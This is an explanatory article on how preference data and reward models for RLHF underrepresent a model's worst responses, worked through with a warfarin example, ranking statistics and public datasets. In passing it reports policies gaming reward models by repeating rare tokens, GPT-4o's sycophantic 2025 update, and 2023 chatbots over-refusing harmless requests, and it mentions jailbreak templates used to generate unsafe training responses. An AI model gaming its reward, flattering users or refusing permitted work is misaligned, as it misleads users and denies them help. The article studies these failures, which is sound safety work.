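# Preference data that says little about the worst responses a model can give

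## What is preference data, and which responses count as the worst?

Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt people, or a model judging in their place, preferred. Developers use it to train language models for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as clarity, tact or usefulness. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with ChatGPT and is still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the contents of the training corpus.

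### One prompt, from samples to update

Suppose a user asks, "I take warfarin, a blood thinner. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" The language model in training, called the policy, gives every possible text some probability and draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield different responses. To collect preference data, a developer draws two. Response A warns that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. Response B declines to give medical advice and says nothing else. An annotator reads both and picks A, so A is labeled the chosen response and B the rejected one. The prompt and the labeled pair become one row of the dataset.

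That row records little of the annotator's judgement. Some developers let annotators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, before training, these developers reduce the mark to which response was preferred. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often just the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is false.

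The developer then fits a reward model to many thousands of such rows. A reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

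Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Say the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.2. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17. Training widens the gap in favor of the response the annotator picked. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss on this pair is about 0.05, so the model has little left to learn from it.

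This calculation depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of −98.0 and −98.8 produce the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This also holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. So a dataset of comparisons can't distinguish a prompt with two excellent responses from a prompt with two dreadful ones if the gap is the same.

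With the reward model in hand, the developer turns back to the policy. The policy draws fresh responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. No human reads these responses. If left to run freely, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (word fragments) because an accident of training made the reward model score them highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying:

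$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that training began from. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Lambert describes the penalty as still the most common restraint in 2026.

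This objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the gap of 0.8 between A and B multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1.6}$, or about five. A low score never removes a response, but makes it rarer by a factor that depends on how low the score is.

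Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around: if a score determines the best policy, then a policy also determines a score, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one score from another. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss and one can train the policy on the pairs directly:

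$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad s = \beta\,[\,\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,]$$

with $s$ the score that the policy implies for a response $y$ to the prompt, less the term that cancels. DPO is cheaper and simpler than the full procedure, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct, among others. In its basic form DPO draws no new responses during training, so the pairs in the file are all it has. It also has an odd habit, which Lambert describes: training often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the pairs.

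### Two lower tails

So far, the developer has sampled one good response and one weak one to the warfarin prompt. More sampling would turn up rarer responses. Suppose response C says that a tablet or two of ibuprofen is nothing to worry about, and response D, which is long, confident and neatly organised, recommends the maximum dose every day for a week. Both are in the lower tail for this prompt, meaning the worst few responses the policy can give to it, ranked by true quality. (The upper tail is the best few.) "True quality" here means how a careful judge who knows the subject and considers the consequences would rate a response. An annotator with two minutes to spare may rate it differently.

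The worst responses to a single prompt can be very rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a query as the probability that one response drawn for it is harmful. For some of their queries, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more draws. They contrast this focus on outputs with most safety testing, which examines the distribution of inputs.

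The other lower tail is across inputs and consists of rare requests on which the policy does badly. A bad response may be quite likely once such a request arrives. Conversations with people in crisis are the obvious example. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The Decoder gives the company's figure for signs of psychosis or mania as about 0.07%. In a sample of one random conversation from each of 10,000 users, at most about fifteen, on average, would show the suicidal indicators. Yet 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health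 experts on such conversations, rather than waiting for ordinary sampling to cover them.

The two tails meet once a model is in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability $p_i$ of producing a particular bad behaviour. They then ask two things of a batch of $n$ queries: how large the largest $p_i$ is, and how likely it is that at least one response in the batch goes wrong. The latter is

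$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

and it climbs quickly with $n$. A million queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk produce one bad response on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Averages over a few hundred test prompts would show nothing at all.

A response can rank low without being dangerous. The lower tail of responses to a request for a birthday limerick holds verse that doesn't scan. Response B, the refusal, is poor but harmless. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that, just as uselessly and harmlessly, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because they took the word to mean violence. C and D are dangerous, since a user who follows them may end up in hospital. The distinction matters for the data because an annotator who is asked only which response is more helpful might well put the refusal last, below a fluent answer that includes a dangerous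 dose. Angell and colleagues measure harm with an automated judge instead of preferences. The judge rates each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a rating of 0.75 or above counts as harmful.

### What a reward model can get wrong

The simplest way a reward model can fail is by scoring the rejected response above the chosen one. Developers check for this with pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

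A reward model can also get the order right and the probability wrong. If it predicts that A beats D with probability 0.55 when annotators would choose A 99 times in 100, the prediction still counts as correct under pairwise accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define it formally for rankings. For pairs, their definition requires, for example, that the first response win 70% of the comparisons in which the model gives it a 70% chance. One can measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency. They applied a version of this measure to reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses, and found that better calibrated models also tended to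 be more accurate, with some exceptions.

A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about bad responses. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model whose confidence differs from its accuracy by less than 3% on average, after a rescaling fitted on half of the test set. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrected open preference models for possible overconfidence and brought their predictions closer to the observed frequencies. Both results are averages over the pairs in the test set. If bad responses appear in 2% of the pairs and the model is off by 40 percentage points on each of those pairs, they add at most 0.8 points to the average. Thies and colleagues consider rankings of the top few items and leave out rankings of the worst few as "much less practically relevant". That choice is sensible for film recommendations but harder to defend for a system that answers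 questions about warfarin.

Comparisons alone also can't establish whether a response is acceptable, meaning good enough to show anyone, because they determine only the gaps between scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe the consequence for best-of-n selection, where a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If all n are unacceptable, the system returns the least bad. To address this, they let annotators reject every response. This "outside option" gets a fixed score of zero, and each response's score becomes the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score then means that the response is acceptable by the annotators' standard for that prompt.

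These failures produce two errors in the lower tail with very different consequences. The scores below are invented, and the responses are listed in their true order, from best to worst.

| Response to the warfarin prompt | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: warns of bleeding, suggests a pharmacist | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: declines to answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C: says a tablet or two is fine | −2.5 | −2.5 |
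| D: recommends the maximum dose for a week | −2.0 | 1.1 |

Reward model 1 misorders two bad responses by scoring D above C, even though D gives more dangerous advice, but it scores both far below A and B. Reward model 2 overrates D, scoring it almost as high as the harmless refusal, perhaps because D is long and sounds confident.

Both reward models rank the four responses A, B, D, C. Each gets five of the six possible pairs right, so they have the same pairwise accuracy. They differ only in the gap between B and D. Reward model 1 gives B a 96% chance of beating D, and reward model 2 gives it 52%. By the formula for the best policy, again with $\beta$ at 0.5, training on reward model 1 cuts the odds of D against B by a factor of about 600, while training on reward model 2 cuts them by about a fifth.

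Something like the overrated kind of bad response may explain a well-known failure in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively agreeable. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful. Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

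An annotator who compares only responses A and B gives no direct evidence about responses C and D. The reward model has to extrapolate their scores from other prompts and other pairs. How much does the usual preference data reveal about the worst responses a policy can give, and when does it matter if the reward model is wrong about them?

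## Why does preference data gather at the good end?

Preference data can end up with few bad responses even if nobody decides to leave them out. Most bad responses never appear in the samples a developer draws, and several ordinary steps remove many of those that do.

### Sampling from a model that already behaves well

Before collecting comparisons, a developer usually trains the model to imitate good example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then compare responses from this fine-tuned model, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. Suppose the model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws. If the developer samples two responses to each of 100,000 prompts, about 20 of the 200,000 responses will be harmful.

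If annotators spot the harm, about 20 rows show a harmful response losing to a harmless one. Probably no row compares two harmful responses. If responses are drawn independently and the harm rate is the same for every prompt, both responses are harmful in one of every 100 million pairs on average. Real harmful responses cluster on certain prompts, so a few such pairs might appear, but the expected number of harmful responses is still 20.

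Many of the remaining pairs are close calls. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaged the ten gaps between the two responses' scores for each pair. Many of the averages were near zero. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses ask, in nearly identical words, what kind of running or program the user wants. When the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation data, it agreed with the original label 54% of the time where the gap was near zero and 96% of the time where the gap was widest. Since a fine-tuned model mostly produces tolerable responses, much of the annotation goes into near-ties between acceptable responses.

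### What best-of-n selection does to the lower tail

Some developers apply best-of-n selection before they annotate, so annotators see only the responses that an existing reward model scored highest. To see the effect, rank every response the policy could give to the prompt by true quality, and let a response's quantile $u$ be the share of draws that are no better than it. For a single random draw, every quantile between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n draws has a quantile of at most $u$ only if all n draws do, so

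$$P(U_{\text{best}} \le u) = u^n$$

The chance that the winner comes from the lower half is therefore $0.5^n$, which shrinks very fast.

| Responses drawn (n) | Average quantile of the winner | Chance that the winner is below the median | Chance that the winner is in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 |
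| 16 | 0.94 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

When n is 16, half of all winners come from the top 4.2% of responses. If both responses in a pair are winners selected this way, their quantiles differ by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for two unselected samples.

All of this assumes that the reward model ranks the n responses correctly. Suppose instead that it ranks one kind of harmful response above everything else, and that the policy gives such a response once in 10,000 draws. The winner is then harmful whenever at least one of the 16 draws is, which happens for about one prompt in 625. Selection still removes the bad responses that the reward model scores low, but it makes the overrated ones about sixteen times as common. That can be useful if the annotator notices the harm, because the resulting comparison can be used to correct the reward model, but an annotator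 who favors long, confident answers, as the reward model does, will not supply that comparison.

A response's quantile is also relative to its prompt. If half of the policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, all 16 draws will be harmful once in 65,536 tries. If 90% are harmful, this happens about 19% of the time. So best-of-n selection removes rare bad responses to ordinary prompts far more thoroughly than bad responses that are common on rare, difficult prompts. Whether those common bad responses reach the dataset depends mostly on whether anyone collects the prompts that produce them.

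### Anthropic's three batches

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, gives an early and unusually detailed record of preference data shifting toward better responses. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and compared two responses at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others, called red-team conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one.

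The first batch used a model trained to behave as if a set of exemplary dialogues preceded every conversation. It produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. For the second batch, the researchers added best-of-n selection, usually with n = 16, using a reward model trained on the first batch. This produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-team comparisons. The third batch came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. It contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team comparisons. The red-team share fell from 49% to 4% to zero across the three batches.

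The team sought data on increasingly good responses because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the policy. They attributed the drop in reliability to a shortage of data in that range. To add more, they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, retrained the reward model on the old and new data together, and repeated the process, which they called iterated online training.

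The final reward model gave held-out helpfulness responses higher scores with each successive batch. Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of policies trained on two datasets of equal size, one drawn only from the first batch and the other drawn evenly from all three. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Both datasets contained only helpfulness comparisons, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the rise in response quality affects judgements of harmful responses.

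The early red-team comparisons stayed in the training mix for the final models, but they mostly record how the first model misbehaved, and a later policy may fail in other ways. Bai and colleagues also complained that these comparisons contained too few good responses. A model could learn from them what to avoid, but little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. The team therefore advised others to have workers choose the better response in such conversations too, which would shift even the red-team data toward the good end.

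Later developers have had a further reason to keep collecting preference data. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on one distribution of responses may do poorly on another, so a changed policy may call for fresh annotation. Each round of training also makes the worst responses rarer before the next round of sampling begins. Under reward model 1, the odds of the dangerous warfarin response D against the refusal fell by a factor of about 600. If D had once made up one response in 10,000, a developer would now need about six million draws to see it. Under reward model 2, which overrated D, it would keep appearing at nearly its old rate. Fresh samples can therefore expose bad responses that the reward model overrates, but they are poor at checking the low scores it already gives, because the policy now rarely produces the responses that received them.

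Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of what a policy writes. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by showing workers several versions of the policy at once.

### Filters and winners

Developers discard many of the responses they sample. The bluntest method is to fine-tune only on the best responses, which leaves no record of the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes generating up to 16 responses to each programming prompt and using automatically written tests to filter out the incorrect ones. For instructions with checkable requirements, the developers also kept only correct responses. This is a sensible way to teach a model to program, but it means that by the time developers collect preference data, the model has already trained on examples that exclude the known failures.

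Filters on the pairs themselves are milder, but they often favor better responses too. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference, which removes near-ties at any level of quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter filter to five public datasets. The prompt had to be clear and not very easy, and an independent reward model had to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The chosen response also had to score above its dataset's 25th percentile in four of the datasets, and above the 80th in the fifth, which contains only code. The researchers later relaxed parts of this recipe to recover some mathematics, programming and instruction-following pairs.

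Two of these rules can remove pairs that contain bad responses. Annotators might compare the two dangerous answers about ibuprofen and correctly prefer the milder one, C, to D. If the reward model scored both low, C would fall below the threshold and the pair would be removed. Annotators might also prefer the refusal, B, to D, while the independent reward model scored D slightly higher. The agreement rule would then remove the pair as a labeling mistake, even though the reward model made the mistake.

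In four of the five datasets, 20–30% of pairs failed the agreement test. Many of their labels are probably wrong, and removing those pairs seems to help. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the largest original dataset, yet it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score across 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. One tests for common falsehoods, but none tests whether the model helps with dangerous requests. Djuhera and colleagues had safety labels for every sample but left them out of the recipe, because earlier work had found no significant correlation between safety labels and performance after training.

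In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) deliberately raise the quality of the worst responses. They first sampled several responses to each of 1,500 prompts and found that clearer prompts improved both the best and the worst. They then built a loop that samples two responses to a prompt and scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites the prompt, the model answers again, and the process repeats up to three times. The threshold was high enough that only about 30% of the model's initial responses reached it.

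The authors reason that a model soon has little left to learn from a trivially bad rejected response. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the refined data raised a Llama model's win rate from 39.7% to 47.8%. In a human evaluation, 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the original task. But safety is one of the criteria for rewriting, so the loop may also soften some of the requests most likely to draw a harmful answer.

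### What current datasets contain

Most leading developers do not publish their preference pairs, so outsiders can inspect only public datasets. Djuhera and colleagues studied five, ranging from about 10,700 prompts to 272,898 pairs. Requests for information make up 38–51% of the four general datasets, while requests for advice, where a bad answer might do more damage, make up 3–7%. An automated check rated 95–98% of the samples safe. A flagged sample may consist of a harmful request and two polite refusals, so the check does not show how many responses were harmful.

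Safety data also makes up a small share of larger mixtures. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, a collection of about 796,000 comparisons for training reward models. Nearly 43% come from UltraFeedback, a general dataset labeled by GPT-4, while PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, supplies 26,874, or 3.4%. The list includes the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data but not the red-team half. In the preference data for Olmo 3, prompts from safety datasets account for 5.9% of the 200,000 used for the reasoning model and 10.3% of the 259,922 used for the ordinary chat model. Even a safety prompt may not produce a harmful response, because both of the models that answer it may refuse.

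*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports how many responses in two public datasets are harmful. GPT-4o-mini judged each response against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. In 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, 6.6% of the chosen responses and 12.8% of the rejected ones were unsafe, about one in ten overall. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the shares were 82.2% and 97.9%, about nine in ten overall. Many harmful responses are therefore available, but mainly in datasets built to contain them. It is also unclear whether such a policy would catch response D, which gives bad medical advice to a user with an innocent question.

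The PKU figures imply that at least 80% of the dataset's pairs compare two unsafe responses. Such pairs are scarce elsewhere, and they give direct evidence of how bad responses rank against each other. Kumar and colleagues removed them when preparing data for DPO. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so that training would never favor one harmful response over another. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but a reward model later trained on the cleaned data will learn that unsafe responses rank below safe ones without any direct evidence of which unsafe responses are worse.

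Some developers now deliberately generate bad responses for their preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes how its developers did this for safety data. They produced unsafe responses to harmful requests using jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. They also prompted models directly and used a classifier to pick out the harmful results. They then paired every unsafe response, as the rejected member, with a safe response as the chosen member. This fixes the shortage of harmful responses for one category of prompts, but it again leaves out comparisons between harmful responses.

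Pairing the best response with the worst is more widespread, and it counteracts the drift toward the good end. When Olmo 3's developers tried to improve an older dataset by using stronger models to write the responses, performance didn't improve and sometimes fell. They suspected that the responses had become too uniformly good to offer a useful contrast. So they made sure that weaker models always contributed, and used the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one. For other pairs, they skipped the judging and had a model with 32 billion parameters write the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion write the rejected response. They filtered only the chosen responses for unwanted content, reasoning that a flawed rejected response may provide a useful contrast.

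These rejected responses are low-quality, but seldom in the way that matters for rare harms. The larger reasoning model averaged 83.2 on a set of benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1, so the chosen and rejected responses differ largely in competence, with the rejected ones containing failed proofs and broken code. These are also the small model's mistakes, and the policy in training may never make them.

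Taking the worst of several samples from the policy itself would avoid that problem, but it can't reach far into the tail. The worst of n draws falls within the worst fraction $p$ of responses with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is about $np$ when $p$ is small. The worst of four has an average quantile of 0.2, an unremarkable weak response. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, it is harmful for about one prompt in 2,500. A developer with 100,000 prompts would get about 40 harmful responses this way, and collecting 1,000 would take ten million draws.

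Even when all four responses are ranked, the training data may not include a comparison between the two worst. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier method, Curri-DPO, in which a judge ranks four responses to each prompt and the developer pairs the best one with each of the other three, so no pair compares the third response with the fourth.

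## How much does a ranking reveal about the response placed last?

An annotator who ranks all four answers to the warfarin question has to decide whether C or D is worse, while one who only names the best answer does not. Rankings therefore reveal more about bad responses, though less than one might hope. How much a ranking reveals about its worst response depends mostly on whether another response in the list is nearly as bad.

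### A ranking as a chain of choices

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and carries on until one response is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything still in the list. If the annotator ranks K responses in the order 1, 2, ..., K, the probability of that ranking is

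$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 2.0, 1.2, −2.0 and −2.5. The annotator picks A from the four with probability 0.68, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.94, then C over D with probability 0.62. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of about 0.40.

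Ranking four responses takes only three choices because, as *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) points out, filling all the other places settles the last one. The annotator never picks D, the response placed last, so the only evidence about D comes from the annotator picking other responses over it. The first choice reveals very little about D, which had less than a 1% chance of beating the other three, but the last choice reveals far more because D had a 38% chance of beating C.

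Fisher information quantifies this difference. It measures how precisely a type of observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, here a response's score. The standard error of the best possible estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information from all the observations.

For a single choice the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the chance that the annotator picks a given response. If its score rises slightly, the log-probability of the observed choice changes at a rate of $1-p$ if the annotator picked that response and $-p$ if not. These two rates average to zero, and their variance is the Fisher information:

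$$I = p(1-p)$$

This peaks at 0.25 when the choice is a coin flip and approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain. For a ranking, the information is the sum of these terms over every step at which the response is still in the list, as in Han and Xu's *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023). In the warfarin ranking, the three choices contribute 0.007, 0.023 and 0.235 to the information about D, so nearly 90% of it comes from the choice between D and C.

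### Seven good responses and one bad one

A bad response is typically the only one in its list. Suppose an annotator sees eight responses, seven of them equally good and one with a score 4 units lower. The table shows how much information different kinds of annotation provide about a response's score when all the other scores are known. The last column shows roughly how many annotations are needed to estimate the bad response's score with a standard error of 0.5.

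| What the annotator supplies | Information about the bad response | Information about each good response | Annotations needed for the bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of the eight | 0.0026 | 0.12 | 1,500 |
| The top three, in order | 0.0092 | 0.35 | 430 |
| A full ranking of the eight | 0.046 | 0.63 | 90 |
| A comparison of the bad response with one good one | 0.018 | 0.018 | 230 |
| A comparison of the bad response with an equally bad one | 0.25 | none | 16 |

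Naming the best of the eight responses gives about 47 times as much information about each good response as about the bad one. Ranking all eight lowers that ratio to about 14. Compared with naming only the best, a full ranking gives five times as much information about each good response and more than 17 times as much about the bad one.

The Plackett-Luce model gives the later choices in a ranking as much weight as the earlier ones, and the later choices are the ones that bear on the bad response. But the bad response is compared only with much better ones and finishes last about 95% of the time, so its last place reveals little about its score. A single comparison with an equally bad response gives more information about that score than five full rankings do, and the annotator reads two responses instead of eight.

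The table assumes that the other bad response's score is already known. If neither score is known, comparing the two bad responses reveals only the gap between them. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) studied this problem in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, for users who each rank a few items from a large catalogue. If the items fall into two groups and nobody compares an item in one with an item in the other, the lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate is infinite. A developer who collected only good-good and bad-bad pairs would know the order within each group but nothing about how far apart the groups are.

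Responses of middling quality can link excellent responses to terrible ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, estimating a gap of 8 units directly takes about 20 times as many comparisons as estimating it through three intermediate responses spaced 2 units apart. For a gap of 4, using one response halfway between cuts the number of comparisons by a third. A developer who pairs excellent responses only with terrible ones collects none of these intermediate comparisons.

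A reward model can also link the groups because it scores every response with the same parameters, so what it learns from one prompt can carry over to another. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes a simplified version in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and the weights are learned. The paper's error guarantee depends on how the compared responses differ in those features. Suppose one feature records how dangerous a recommended dose is. If the two responses in every training pair have the same value for that feature, the data carry no information about its weight, however many pairs there are. If the only differences are between safe answers and dangerous ones, the model can learn that danger is bad, but it has to extrapolate to score a lethal dose below a risky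 one.

### Recording only the top places

Developers often keep less than the full ranking. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a statistical software package, distinguishes two kinds of partial ranking. In a top-n ranking, the annotator ranks the best few responses and places the rest below them in no order. In a subset ranking, the annotator fully ranks some of the responses and never considers the others.

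A top-n ranking records only the first n choices in the chain. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* shows that this is equivalent to averaging over every possible order of the unranked responses, so the likelihood stays correct but the developer has less evidence. In the eight-response example, recording only the top three discards 80% of the information about the bad response, compared with 44% of the information about each good one.

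Much of the research on partial rankings concerns finding the best item, and a top-n ranking suits that purpose well. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers an algorithm that repeatedly shows a small set of items to identify one that is nearly the best. It finds that observing the order of the top m items can make learning about m times as fast as observing only the winner. Someone searching for the best item has little reason to care about the order of the last two. Han and Xu, who want to estimate every score, show that each extra recorded place reduces the standard error. They also warn that the computation needed to calculate the standard error grows very fast with the length of the list, and they did not use the full ranking for races with up to 14 horses. With eight responses, the amount of computation is no reason to drop the bottom places.

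Ranking only a subset of responses can reveal more about the bad ones. If a developer already suspects that four responses are bad, an annotator can rank just those four. When they are equally bad, the ranking carries about 0.48 units of information about each one, ten times what the full ranking of eight carried about its one bad response. The Plackett-Luce model uses the same scores whichever responses are ranked together, so these rankings can go into the same training set as the ordinary ones.

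### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Most reward model training accepts only pairs, so developers usually split rankings into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Each ranking of K responses became K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of eight yields 28. Zhu and colleagues prove that this pairwise method converges on the correct scores as data accumulates, but that fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient. Han and Xu also find that the pairwise method converges, and Hajek and colleagues show that it comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error rate when the range of scores is limited.

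Splitting a ranking into pairs loses more information about the bad response than about the good ones. In the eight-response example, it retains about 89% of the full ranking's information about each good response and about 68% of its information about the bad one. This happens because pairs from one ranking are correlated. When the annotator places the bad response unusually high, it wins several pairs at once, and splitting treats that one odd judgement as several independent upsets. The loss is modest, and much smaller than the loss from dropping the bottom places.

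Keeping only some of the pairs can do more damage. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) studies partial orders, such as the one implied when a user gives one film a single star and two others two stars each. It describes earlier results showing that treating every implied pair as an independent comparison can lead to wrong scores even with unlimited data. Keeping only the pairs that are safe to use avoids the bias but throws away much of the evidence. The paper's method breaks each partial order into pieces larger than pairs, such as "these three are below those two", and uses more computing time to gain accuracy.

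The same kind of bias affects the popular practice of pairing the best response with the worst. Suppose rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and a developer keeps only the first and last response from each ranking of eight. A bad response wins such a pair only if it ranks first and a good response ranks last, which is much rarer than the bad response ranking above that good one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would estimate the reward gap between good and bad responses at about 5.9 instead of 4, so the developer's reward model would separate them more sharply than the annotators' judgements justify.

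### Giving the top places more weight

A developer can record the full ranking and still train mostly on the top of it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed a method from web search called LambdaLoss. It uses the ordinary pairwise loss on every pair in the list, but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$w_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_j)} \right|$$

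$G$ is the gain, $2^{\psi}-1$, where $\psi$ is a quality label between 0 and 1. The model's current scores during training determine the ranks, and the labels supply the correct order. The second factor shrinks toward the bottom of the list, which makes sense for a search engine whose users rarely look past the first few results.

The LambdaLoss family includes other weights. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to train models in five languages besides English. It describes the standard version as prioritizing the top of the list, and most of its experiments use a variant called nDCG2, which depends only on how far apart two ranks are. The table shows the rank factor for both versions in a list of eight.

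| Ranks of the two responses | Standard weight | nDCG2 weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.018 | 0.369 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.685 | 0.018 |

The standard weight puts little emphasis on the order of bad responses but still penalizes ranking one too high. If the gain gaps are equal, swapping the top two responses matters about 21 times as much as swapping the bottom two. The largest weight goes to the pair in first and eighth place. If the model ranks a terrible response first, every pair that includes it gets a large weight, and training pushes its score down hard.

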